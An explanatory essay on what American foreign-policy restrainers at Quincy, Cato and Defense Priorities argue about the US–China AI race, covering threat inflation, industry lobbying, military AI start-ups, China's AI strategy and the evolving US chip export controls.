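# What American advocates of foreign-policy restraint say about the US–China AI race

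## What is the restraint school, and who in it writes about AI?

Restraint is a school of thought in American foreign policy whose adherents, known as restrainers, want the United States to define its interests narrowly, keep fewer military commitments and rarely use force. The school developed in universities in the 1990s, after the Soviet collapse left the United States without a rival, and gained a wider audience after the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Restrainers include libertarians, progressives, conservatives and academic theorists of war, and several Washington think tanks now employ them. In recent years, some have begun to write about artificial intelligence, particularly the common view in Washington that the United States and China are racing to lead in it, basing their arguments on older ones about power and war.

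### Grand strategy and its rival versions

A grand strategy is a state's overall theory of how to use its military, economic and diplomatic means to make itself secure. Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, described it in *A Grand Strategy of Restraint* (2008) as a ranking of threats and remedies, with reasons why each remedy should work. He wrote that grand strategy is "ultimately about fighting". In his view, trade, pandemics and human rights may be worthy concerns of foreign policy, but anyone who links them to military power has to demonstrate the link. The same rule applies to AI. An American government may want its companies to outsell Chinese ones even if national survival doesn't depend on it, and a restrainer will ask anyone who claims that it does to explain why.

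Primacy is the grand strategy of keeping the United States much stronger than any rival. Liberal hegemony is primacy used to spread and defend liberal democracy and a US-led order. Most people who use the phrase are critics, though Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2024), from the research organisation RAND and Texas A&M University, note that John Ikenberry, a scholar who favours an active American role, has used it too. Posen argues against liberal hegemony in his 2014 book *Restraint*. As a former soldier explained in Defense One's *Does America Really Need To Be the Leader of the Free World?* (2014), Posen's label covers both neoconservatives, who trust in overwhelming military power, and liberals who would rather work through allies and institutions. The two camps quarrel constantly, but Posen thinks they disagree more about how the United States should pursue its goals than about how ambitious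 those goals should be.

"Come Home, America", the founding text of restraint, was published by Eugene Gholz, Daryl Press and Harvey Sapolsky in the journal *International Security* in 1997, when most of the foreign-policy establishment thought American dominance called for more activism. According to The American Conservative, a magazine sympathetic to them, they wanted a return to the noninterventionism of George Washington. Twelve years later, they and Benjamin Friedman proposed that the United States ask some questions before helping a partner: whether the partner has tried its own resources and its neighbours', whether America has an immediate interest or a special debt, and whether practical action would improve anything (Sapolsky, Friedman and colleagues, 2009). They wanted no alliance to be permanent.

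Posen's book sets out the school's case at full length. MIT News reported that he wants an active and well-honed military, and that he starts from the position that a rich, nuclear-armed country can be choosy. But he objects to the habit of using that military to remake other societies, which he thinks wastes money and provokes resistance.

Offshore balancing is the strategy of letting regional states check a rising power, with the United States stepping in only if they cannot. *From Preponderance to Offshore Balancing, America's Future Grand Strategy* (Layne 1997) was an early statement of it, and *The Case for Offshore Balancing* (Mearsheimer and Walt 2016) is the most cited. John Mearsheimer, of the University of Chicago, and Stephen Walt, of Harvard, say three regions outside the Americas matter: Europe, Northeast Asia and the Persian Gulf. If no state looked able to dominate one of these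 regions, the United States would keep no ground or air forces there. If one did, its neighbours would be the first line of defence, and American forces would arrive only when the neighbours were failing and leave as soon as they could. Mearsheimer and Walt would therefore end the American military presence in Europe. They pointed out that the United States produced 46 percent of NATO's combined output but paid about 75 percent of its military spending.

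Mearsheimer and Walt want the United States to be "ideally, the dominant state on the planet", and they recommend offshore balancing as the cheaper way to stay there. They make an exception for China, which is likely to become much stronger than its neighbours. Those neighbours lie far apart, which makes a coalition hard to form, so the United States may have to lead one. A critic replied in a 2016 commentary for Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, that their analysis instead supported either giving up the role of superpower altogether or a more selective form of engagement. The criticism has some force, because making an exception for the strongest rival keeps much of the expensive part of American strategy in place.

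Defenders of the present strategy usually call it deep engagement. Under it, the United States remains the leading provider of security in East Asia, Europe and the Middle East, with allies and troops in each region. They argue that a withdrawal would revive great-power rivalry and eventually drag the United States into a larger war. Mearsheimer and Walt answer that American activism started or fuelled several wars in the Middle East. One weakness in the restrainers' own case is that part of their early confidence rested on figures that are now outdated. In 2008, Posen put China's share of world output at 5 percent at market exchange rates, against 28 percent for the United States, and judged China barely competitive with Japan. China's economy passed Japan's in 2010. In *Grand strategy*, a 2024 explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, McCallion still considered it improbable that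 any one state would dominate Eurasia, and based the case for restraint on that judgement.

### The theory underneath

Much of this comes from realism, a family of theories in which states compete for power or security because no world government protects them. Realists differ over how much power is enough. According to McCallion, Kenneth Waltz held that beyond a certain point more power only frightens others into resisting, while Mearsheimer thinks that a state gets safer the stronger it becomes. Realism does not always lead to restraint. Priebe and colleagues point out that some realists support deep engagement because they believe a dominant state keeps the peace by enforcing rules.

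Balancing means building up one's own strength or finding allies to offset a stronger or threatening state. States often prefer to leave this to others, which realists call passing the buck, and restrainers think American protection encourages allies to do this. The prediction that states will balance supports restraint because it gives reason to expect that Japan or Germany would do more if America did less, and that an American push for dominance will drive its rivals to arm and cooperate.

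In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make another less secure, so both arm. China's nuclear buildup is an example if Beijing's motives are mainly defensive, though outsiders cannot be sure that they are. Beijing long kept a small arsenal, and McCallion attributes the recent buildup to the growing rivalry with the United States, saying that China wants enough missiles for some to survive a first strike. From Washington, the same missiles look like a threat. In Chivvis and Kahl's *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a podcast conversation, Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, listed the buildup among the direct dangers to the American homeland. Both men could be right, since missiles that can survive an attack can also be used to launch one.

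Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. Mearsheimer and Walt make this charge against people who treat terrorism and international crime as reasons to police the world. They consider these problems a nuisance and "hardly existential threats". The charge is hard to prove because the accuser has to show how large the danger really is, and evidence that somebody profits from the alarm doesn't show that.

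### Who counts as a restrainer

Priebe and colleagues count as a restrainer anyone who calls for a substantial cut in American military engagement in at least one of East Asia, Europe and the Middle East. That can mean settling disputes with rivals, loosening alliances, bringing troops home or setting a higher bar for the use of force. The team read work by restrainers and interviewed sixteen of them, thirteen from think tanks and three from universities. The centres that employ the team receive money from the Charles Koch Foundation and the Stand Together Trust, which also fund restrainers.

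People support that prescription for different reasons. In the team's typology, realists think that dominance is self-defeating because other states balance against it. Conservatives fear for the American way of life. The libertarians among them worry about an overly powerful executive, and the nationalists worry about tradition and social cohesion. Progressives object that Washington uses military tools when the problem is inequality or climate change. These motives can lead to disagreement about China, and the team found deep and growing differences on that subject.

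The test for who counts as a restrainer leaves out views on technology policy, because many people share a restrainer's conclusions about AI without sharing the reasons. Chip controls are the clearest example. These US rules, greatly widened in October 2022, restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, has opposed the controls and has a great deal of revenue at stake. A 2025 analysis in Phenomenal World, a journal of political economy, traced the weakening of support for the controls partly to American technology executives who had reached the limits of what they could earn under them. Nvidia does not meet the test, even if restrainers quote its chief executive, because it does not campaign to withdraw US troops from Europe or the Gulf.

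In September 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a centrist think tank with close ties to the defence establishment, published a commentary that also doubted the controls, on purely practical grounds (CNAS 2024). It described smugglers moving controlled chips into China and Nvidia redesigning its products to stay within the rules, and it concluded that controls on physical goods had proved hard to make work. But its author wanted America to compete more effectively, whereas a restrainer would first ask how much of the competition America needs to win.

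Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025, is hard to classify. He is the best-known prioritizer, meaning someone who would cut US commitments elsewhere to concentrate on countering China. Priebe and colleagues require restraint in only one region, so a prioritizer can pass their test by supporting restraint in Europe. That is too loose for a debate about China. A stricter test would also require the writer to treat doing less as the general rule, so that a commitment against China needs its own justification. Mearsheimer and Walt meet this condition, since they would leave Asia to its own states if they thought those states could cope, but Colby does not, because he wants cuts elsewhere to serve the effort in Asia. Kavanagh and Marschik (2024), writing as restrainers in *Trump is right about Taiwan*, note that Colby's faction would defend Taiwan while admitting that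 American interests there are less than existential. They take that admission as a reason to hold back.

Even so, Mearsheimer's position is close to Colby's. They might well agree on a particular question about chips, and Mearsheimer's reasons would be closer to Colby's than to a libertarian's.

### The institutions and their work on AI

The Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft opened in Washington in late 2019. It is named after John Quincy Adams, who warned in 1821 against going abroad "in search of monsters to destroy", and describes its mission as moving American policy "away from endless war and toward vigorous diplomacy". Its founders wanted a "transpartisan" body, and Democratic congressman Ro Khanna and Republican congressman Andy Biggs both supported it at the launch. According to its launch announcement, *Transpartisan Foreign Policy Think Tank and Action Tank Launches in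 DC*, it began with fourteen staff, more than forty outside fellows, and money from both the right-wing Charles Koch Foundation and George Soros's left-wing Open Society Foundations. One of its first projects was to develop an approach to China that would avoid another cold war.

Quincy is fairly open about its funding. It names every donor of $5,000 or more and takes nothing from foreign governments. The donor list published with Bacevich's *Letter from our Emeritus Chairman* puts the MacArthur Foundation and the Stand Together Trust, part of Charles Koch's philanthropic network, in the top band of $500,000 and above. Open Society was in the top band on an earlier list but is now between $100,000 and $249,000. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave $200,000 to Quincy's East Asia programme to develop an "evidence-based argument" that would counter "dominant narratives of China as an existential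 military threat". The conclusion was set in the grant's purpose, which does not make it false but is a reason to check the evidence with some care. In 2025 the Ford Foundation gave Quincy another $550,000 in general support.

Several people at the Quincy Institute work on subjects close to AI, though none of their job descriptions mentions it. Jake Werner, who directs the East Asia programme, studies US–China economic relations. Michael Swaine works on Chinese security policy. Denis Simon covers science and technology and also holds a senior post at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Karthik Sankaran, in the Global South programme, writes on geoeconomics. Walt sits on the institute's board.

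Quincy's formal papers address technology indirectly. Wagner and Simon (2026), for instance, wrote a policy brief on research ties between the two countries, following a longer paper in November 2025 and an editorial in the journal *Science*. Simon is on Quincy's staff, and Caroline Wagner is a science-policy scholar at Ohio State University. They argue for "smart openness" and against blanket condemnation of joint research. Commentary on AI itself appears more often in Quincy's online magazine, Responsible Statecraft, usually at the length of a newspaper column. *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece about lobbying that includes some original interviews, is typical. The magazine publishes both staff and outside contributors, whose approaches vary. Another contributor, for example, bases the case for restraint on Thomas Aquinas. A column there therefore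 gives its author's view, and Quincy itself may hold no position on the point.

The Cato Institute, which Charles Koch helped found in 1977, is much older. It is funded by private donors and is libertarian, favouring small government, free trade and civil liberties. It is sceptical about war because libertarians think war is usually when governments raise taxes and gather power. Cato hosted Posen when his book *Restraint* came out, and the event notice summarised his verdict on liberal hegemony as "unnecessary, counterproductive, costly, and wasteful". A writer on Cato's blog has warned that scaling back American primacy only slightly would achieve little, and ended the post by borrowing the subtitle of "Come Home, America".

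Cato's best-known writers on defence, trade and technology have been Justin Logan, Scott Lincicome and Jennifer Huddleston, respectively. Its work on AI appears to come mostly from the trade and technology side, in blog posts, op-eds and policy papers about regulation and export controls. A Cato trade scholar who criticises chip controls may be making a free-market argument that would apply equally if China were a friendly country. It counts as a restraint argument only when the scholar ties it to America's military role.

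Defense Priorities, founded in 2016, is the narrowest of the three and the closest to academic realism. Its stated mission is to promote a strong military "used more judiciously to protect America's narrowly defined national interests", along with diplomacy and free trade. It says in its website's funding statement that all its money comes from individuals and foundations and none from any government, but it doesn't name the donors there. Jennifer Kavanagh directs its military analysis, and Lyle Goldstein writes on China and Asia. Its formal paper closest to AI is McCallion's 2022 explainer on semiconductors and Taiwan, which it followed with a public event that November. Its experts mostly discuss AI itself with reporters, and the resulting quotations can show where an expert leans but seldom contain enough argument to test. In November 2026, for example, it listed among its media appearances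 Goldstein's contribution to a news story about a Trump–Xi meeting "amid tensions over AI".

Two larger institutions produce work that overlaps with restraint but doesn't carry the label. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace runs an American Statecraft programme, whose stated aim is a more disciplined foreign policy "cognizant of the limits of American power". Stephen Wertheim, one of Quincy's founders, moved there in 2021. Christopher Chivvis hosts the programme's podcast, and in the episode with Kahl he returned repeatedly to the question of how far the United States should go to stay ahead in AI, which is typical of restrainers. Kahl is not a restrainer, and Carnegie publishes people with a wide range of views.

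The Stimson Center resembles Carnegie in this respect. Its *Staff & Affiliates* page lists grand strategy and artificial intelligence as separate subjects among many, and Emma Ashford, a prominent restrainer, is a senior fellow. Stimson has published one essay whose title a restrainer might have chosen, *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*. But Lisa Klaassen and Broderick McDonald, who wrote it, are outside authors based at British universities, and the Stimson programme that introduced it works on strategic foresight.

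The academic realists founded the school before AI became an issue for it. Mearsheimer and Walt do not mention AI in their 2016 article, but they count research and development among the long-term sources of national power, and they fear a regional hegemon partly because it could build sophisticated weapons. Those views could support guarding America's technological lead against China, or investing at home and leaving China's laboratories alone.

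## Do restrainers believe there is an AI race, and who do they say profits from the idea?

Most Quincy Institute writers who have taken up the AI race treat it as real, but say American companies and officials largely brought it on by exaggerating the danger from China. They think the people who exaggerate the danger benefit from doing so. Several writers outside the restraint school deny that there is a race at all. The disagreement matters for policy because, if the race is real, dropping out may be dangerous even for the country that started it.

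### How a warning turns into a contract

The charge is threat inflation, and the Responsible Statecraft column *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* lays out most of it. The column appears to date from 2024, since it calls Donald Trump a former president and treats his repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI as a promise. It starts with the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, which warned that without action the United States would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade. The columnist takes this as a declaration that an arms race is under way, but the warning is milder than that. A country can lose the lead in an industry without being in danger, and a restrainer would want to know what the United States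 could no longer defend if China's AI were better.

If the danger is coming second, the safest course is to move fast. The commission complained that the government worked at "human speed, not machine speed", and said that delay would leave the next generation to fight a modern adversary with old tools. On this view, time spent checking whether a system works is a risk. The columnist objects that people running at full speed don't stop to ask whether the race is creating new dangers, as the nuclear arms race did.

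Regulation then starts to look unpatriotic. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, has said that officials in Washington who favour regulating AI change their minds when he brings up China. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House of Representatives, said that his party would not support any meaningful regulation of AI, in order to protect American dominance. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist whom the columnist interviewed, inferred that talking about China works, because experienced lobbyists do it a lot and would stop if it didn't.

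Someone can believe in the race and still reject the claim that safety rules would make America lose it. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the quality of large general-purpose models depends mainly on compute, the computing power used to train and run them, and that America has more of it, so safety rules would not make it lose its lead. Because a hawk could accept this argument, it is probably a better answer to the lobbyists than an attack on their motives.

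The companies stand to gain both contracts and freedom from rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, found that the race argument has been used to oppose antitrust enforcement and privacy law and to support public money for AI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a long article from spring 2026 in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, both pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China. Over the same period, Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for the material it trains its models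 on.

Technology executives were invoking Chinese competition before the current AI boom. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restrictions on facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. A year earlier, according to New Yorker reporting that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He reportedly said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch. If that official was right, the episode is a clearer case of threat inflation than most of those in the Responsible Statecraft column, because Altman made a specific claim about a rival's programme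 to people whose job was to know about such programmes.

### The $85 million and other claims

The Responsible Statecraft columnist writes that Meta, Facebook's parent company, spent over $85 million on a campaign against AI regulation through the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that can keep its donors secret. Reporters have traced less than half of that money to Meta. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*, from 2024, reports that American Edge received $38 million from Meta in its 2019 and 2020 fiscal years and another $47.5 million in 2021–22 from a source that nobody has publicly identified. The columnist's figure is probably the sum of these two amounts, $85.5 million.

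Even the $38 million figure is partly inferred. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* found a single $4 million donation in one of the group's tax filings and reasoned that Facebook must have been the only funder. A further $34 million, which would make up the rest, came from an anonymous donor. The Daily Upside's *Meta Bankrolled Influential Anti-Antitrust Lobbying Group* recounts that an unnamed source told CNBC the donor was Facebook. The column states as fact that Meta paid for all of it, which may well be true, but the records only suggest it.

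Most of the money also came too early to serve the purpose the column describes. American Edge spent its first years opposing antitrust action against technology firms, and its donors gave these sums before ChatGPT had made AI regulation a popular cause. Transformer could tie $150,000 to $190,000 directly to AI, which the group spent on Facebook advertising between February and June 2024. Between 6 million and 7.5 million people saw the group's more than 150 ads, one of which called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". There were also newsletter sponsorships and opinion articles, but this is still far less than $85 million. Doug Kelly, who runs American Edge, replied that China has a $1.4 trillion plan to displace the United States as the leader in technology and that his group was informing people about it.

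The column is right, though, that American Edge uses China to argue against regulation, and others at the magazine had noticed this before. Eli Clifton's *For Facebook, Ukraine war offers opportunities to buck regulation*, published after Russia's invasion, reported that the group had joined forces with arms makers to stress the Russian and Chinese threats while Congress was considering antitrust bills. The sums have since grown. Leading the Future, a political action committee that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched in August 2025, raised more than $100 million, and its stated aims include opposing policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. Its offshoot Build American AI, which need not disclose its donors, planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rules in place of state ones, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed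 group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

Two of the columnist's causal claims are weaker than the reporting on lobbyists. To show that racing harms safety, the column cites OpenAI, where Jan Leike resigned as head of a safety team and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But OpenAI was mostly competing with other American companies for customers, and Leike's complaint would make equal sense if China had no AI industry. The columnist also holds that race rhetoric has almost completely blocked meaningful federal legislation. The rhetoric surely helped, but the column concedes that opponents of SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models, relied widely on ordinary economic arguments about innovation. The rhetoric also has not stopped Washington from restraining AI companies. Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen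 Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, a conservative commentary from mid-2026 that praises light regulation, reports that the White House put export controls on America's leading model in June.

### Quincy's case against the weapons start-ups

The Quincy Institute's most developed work on the subject is a 2024 paper about weapons, *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare*, by Michael Brenes, a historian at Yale, and William Hartung, a senior research fellow at Quincy. Their main example is Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field swarms of cheap autonomous weapons within 18 months to offset the size of China's forces. Brenes and Hartung point out that the F-35 fighter took 23 years to go from conception to approval for full production. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator in August 2023 to an association of the contractors who would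 profit from building the weapons.

Brenes and Hartung doubt that technology will do what its sellers promise, citing earlier wars. In Vietnam, the Pentagon built an "electronic battlefield" of sensors to find enemy fighters, who defeated it with decoys and fake bridges. After the 1991 Gulf War, officials and manufacturers claimed that laser-guided weapons had needed only one bomb per target. Government auditors found that American and allied aircraft had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target they destroyed. Brenes and Hartung conclude that the burden of proof lies with anyone who says Replicator would deter China or win a war against it.

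Past disappointments can't show that the next weapon will fail, and one of Brenes and Hartung's examples could support the other side. In Ukraine, many small drones from American start-ups turned out to be expensive and unreliable, so the Ukrainians bought Chinese ones. Brenes and Hartung blame the start-ups, but a hawk could reply that America had fallen behind China in a weapon that soldiers badly wanted, and so should spend more.

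The brief cites three estimates of venture capital investment in military technology. The Wall Street Journal put it at about $6 billion a year. The Financial Times reported that it rose from about $16 billion in 2019 to $33 billion in 2022, and the New York Times gave a total of $125 billion over four years. Brenes and Hartung take the spread as a sign of how little the investors disclose. Limited disclosure is part of the explanation, but the last two figures roughly agree, since $125 billion over four years is about $31 billion a year. The Journal may have used a narrower definition. Many of these companies also sell to civilians, so an estimate depends heavily on whether it counts a firm like SpaceX.

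These sums are also small next to what the established arms makers receive. Five companies, of which Lockheed Martin is the best known, share well over $100 billion of public money in a normal year. The start-ups want a larger share. According to the brief, they pursue it by hiring former officers, who escape the usual lobbying restrictions if they work for an investment firm instead of a contractor, and by pressing the Pentagon to simplify its buying rules. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman who had called for the United States to win a new cold war with China, went to work for Palantir after leaving Congress.

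Schmidt best fits the restrainers' account of mixed motives. He chaired the commission that recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, then funded the Special Competitive Studies Project, which describes itself as a continuation of the commission's work. By around 2021 he was also backing Rebellion Defense, a start-up that made AI software for the battlefield, and in 2023 he founded White Stork, which develops attack drones for Ukraine. Rebellion raised venture capital before it had a single contract, and within two years of its founding investors valued it at $1 billion. It staked its future on a large Pentagon order, which never came despite Schmidt's backing and the alarm about China. The chief executive resigned in 2023, and the private investors bore the losses. Brenes and Hartung call Rebellion a cautionary tale and worry that the government would rescue a similar firm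 that did hold big contracts. That is a guess, though a reasonable one given how Washington has treated the large contractors.

Their remedies are modest, and a reader who thinks China is a grave threat could support all of them. They want Congress to make defence start-ups disclose their investors, tighten the rules on officials who move to the industry, and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave legislators independent technical advice until Congress closed it in 1995.

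Hartung's tone has sharpened since. Hartung (2025), in *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren't Just Greedy—They're Bloodthirsty*, objects to Karp's idea that Americans should find a common purpose in building more efficient weapons. A year later, he and Janet Abou-Elias, a Quincy researcher, criticized a book in which Karp and a co-author call for a new Manhattan Project on military AI to give the United States a permanent advantage over China. Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026), in *Welcome to the Era of the AI-Powered War Machine*, find it hard to imagine "a more impoverished or misguided vision of America's future". Much of the article is denunciation, but it also addresses a fact that complicates the view that these firms only want a bigger budget. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, has said that the United States could defend itself better on perhaps half of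 the present $1 trillion if it stopped buying the wrong things.

Abou-Elias and Hartung find that appealing but want proof. They note that one drone costs far less than a fighter jet, but a military that loses drones in large numbers has to keep replacing them. They also worry that if Luckey is right and AI lets the United States intervene abroad with few American casualties, presidents may be more tempted to go to war. This is the most distinctively restrainer argument in the article, and it would hold even if Karp and Luckey were entirely sincere and China were racing as hard as they say.

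Others have documented the growth of the military AI business without sharing Quincy's wider views. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, Toh and Ayoub (2026) find that Pentagon contracts with specialist AI companies have risen steeply since 2020, with Palantir and Anduril in the lead. A July article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes how those two firms and Andreessen Horowitz have campaigned for looser purchasing rules, and reports signs that the government is responding. Phenomenal World (2026) suggests a motive that has little to do with China: AI has a "profitability problem" that the Pentagon can help with as a customer.

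### What a profit motive can't settle

Warnings about an AI race may be true even if some companies profit from them.

The profit motive also poorly explains who believes in the race. Nvidia calls chip controls misguided and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants tighter controls because he thinks China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Both companies talk about winning, but they want opposite policies. Almost any firm can use talk of a race to argue for the policy it wants, so such talk is weak evidence of whether a policy is sound.

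Some of the most influential believers in the race weren't mainly businesspeople, either. According to Transformer, researchers who worried about catastrophe did much to shape the Biden administration's approach. Jason Matheny, for example, had studied existential risk at Oxford before he worked for the AI commission and then the White House. Several of these people feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. They may have been mistaken, but a wish for defence contracts doesn't explain their belief. Their field still had ties to industry, since Open Philanthropy, which funded much of this research, had also given OpenAI $30 million and had close links with Anthropic.

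The critics also have funders. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer, according to a disclosure in the article. Quincy received its Ford Foundation grant to counter fears of China. The critics' accounts are also not independent of one another. Hashim, whom the Responsible Statecraft columnist interviewed, edits Transformer and co-wrote the research that its 2026 article draws on. Funding and personal connections are not enough to discredit either side's claims.

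### Is China running the same race?

China's actions are the better test of whether there is a race. American fears date largely from 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The goal is ambitious, but it doesn't commit China to pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, or to any contest that ends when someone wins. The more recent AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of Beijing's strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It concentrates on spreading AI through industry, chiefly to raise growth and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

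Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach general AI, and some prominent ones think it will need a body to act in the physical world and doubt the American method of training ever larger language models.

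This is good evidence that Beijing has not organised a state programme to win a race to superintelligence, but weaker evidence that China won't reach it. Transformer emphasises that the Chinese government has not pooled the country's compute under central control, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort. But the United States has not done so either, and American companies are pursuing AGI anyway. The heads of several Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build it too.

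Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. Alibaba would be a fairer comparison, because Zhipu is a young company and Alibaba pays for AI out of a huge existing business. American companies do outspend Chinese ones, putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. But Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, and an adviser at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that staking everything on scale wouldn't make sense for them. A country that can't buy enough chips has to concentrate on other things, whatever it would prefer, so China's present conduct is a poor guide to what it would do with more.

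Those who take the race seriously tend to look at results. The Heritage Foundation commentary says that two Chinese models released in 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, nearly match the best American ones at lower cost, and that Xi Jinping has ordered development to proceed at full speed. Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two races that nobody properly controls, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers, and thinks only money and physical limits hold them back (Ferguson 2026). Looking at results fits the usual realist argument that a state can't be sure of a rival's intentions and so has to watch its capabilities. Restrainers who rely on the wording of Chinese plans are asking Washington to trust stated intentions instead.

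But capability need not mean a race with a single winner. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, rejects that kind of race in *The Myth of the AI Race*, a Foreign Affairs article whose subtitle says neither country can achieve true dominance. Klaassen and McDonald similarly criticize talk of a winner-takes-all contest. Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson, say in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that it isn't a race and isn't worth running. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* distinguishes three kinds of competition: an arms race, in which countries try to keep things from each other; an innovation contest, which can have many winners; and a platform contest, which depends on whose systems other people adopt. The report argues that America is preparing for the arms race while China competes in the other two, and notes that China installs 54 percent of the world's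 new industrial robots.

That is still an ambitious aim, but it changes what is at stake. If countries are competing for customers, one that falls behind can catch up later, and its loss is mostly commercial. The Trump administration has moved some way towards this view. David Sacks, while he was the White House's lead official on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of Chinese, and another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called talk of imminent AGI a distraction. Yet official language still described a fight for supremacy, and the administration's AI plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". The restrainers' case is strongest here, because the government was using the language of survival for what its own officials described as a competition for market share. That case would be much weaker if AGI were close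 and the first country to build it could hold the others back.

Talk of a race can also help create one. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the American plan came out. At one of the meetings, a Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

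## Do chip controls work, according to restrainers and according to the evidence?

Chip controls are the most concrete thing Washington has done about the AI race. They have left Chinese AI companies short of compute, which has probably slowed them down. They have also given Chinese chipmakers customers who used to buy American chips. Among restrainer institutions, the Cato Institute has made the fullest case against the controls. Its economic objections have held up less well than its warnings about giving officials so much discretion.

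Officials have given more than one aim for the controls, which makes success hard to define. Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Biden, said they were "laser-focused" on China's military, according to *The Limits of the China Chip Ban* (2024), a Foreign Affairs article by Hanna Dohmen, Jacob Feldgoise and Charles Kupchan. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave a broader aim, saying that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". Ansgar Baums quotes him in *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), an essay for the Stimson Center. A restrainer could easily accept keeping AI chips out of Chinese weapons, but seeking the largest possible lead is primacy applied to technology. The two aims also call for different evidence, because smugglers might bring in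 enough chips for a weapons laboratory and still leave China's AI companies with far fewer than they want.

### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the widened rules on 7 October 2022. They restricted sales and also barred Americans from supporting advanced chip plants in China, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* explains. The rules judged chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. According to Baums, Nvidia sold versions of its A100 and H100 chips in China after slowing that exchange to below the threshold.

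In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test, so the controls covered the slowed versions too. It also added more chipmaking equipment to the controls and extended the licensing rules to more than 40 countries that might pass chips on to China. In 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have put limits and licensing requirements on AI chip exports to all but 18 close allies, according to *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose supporters include corporations. The rule also covered model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce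 the rule. It formally rescinded most of the rule only in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The new administration changed its policy on sales to China itself several times. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It allowed the H20 again in July and in August granted licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip one generation behind Nvidia's best. BIS formalized this in a January 2026 rule, which requires a separate review of each application and caps exports of any one chip at half of its American sales. CNAS (2026) calculated that China could acquire almost 900,000 chips of H200 strength under this cap. Trump imposed a 25 percent levy on the sales.

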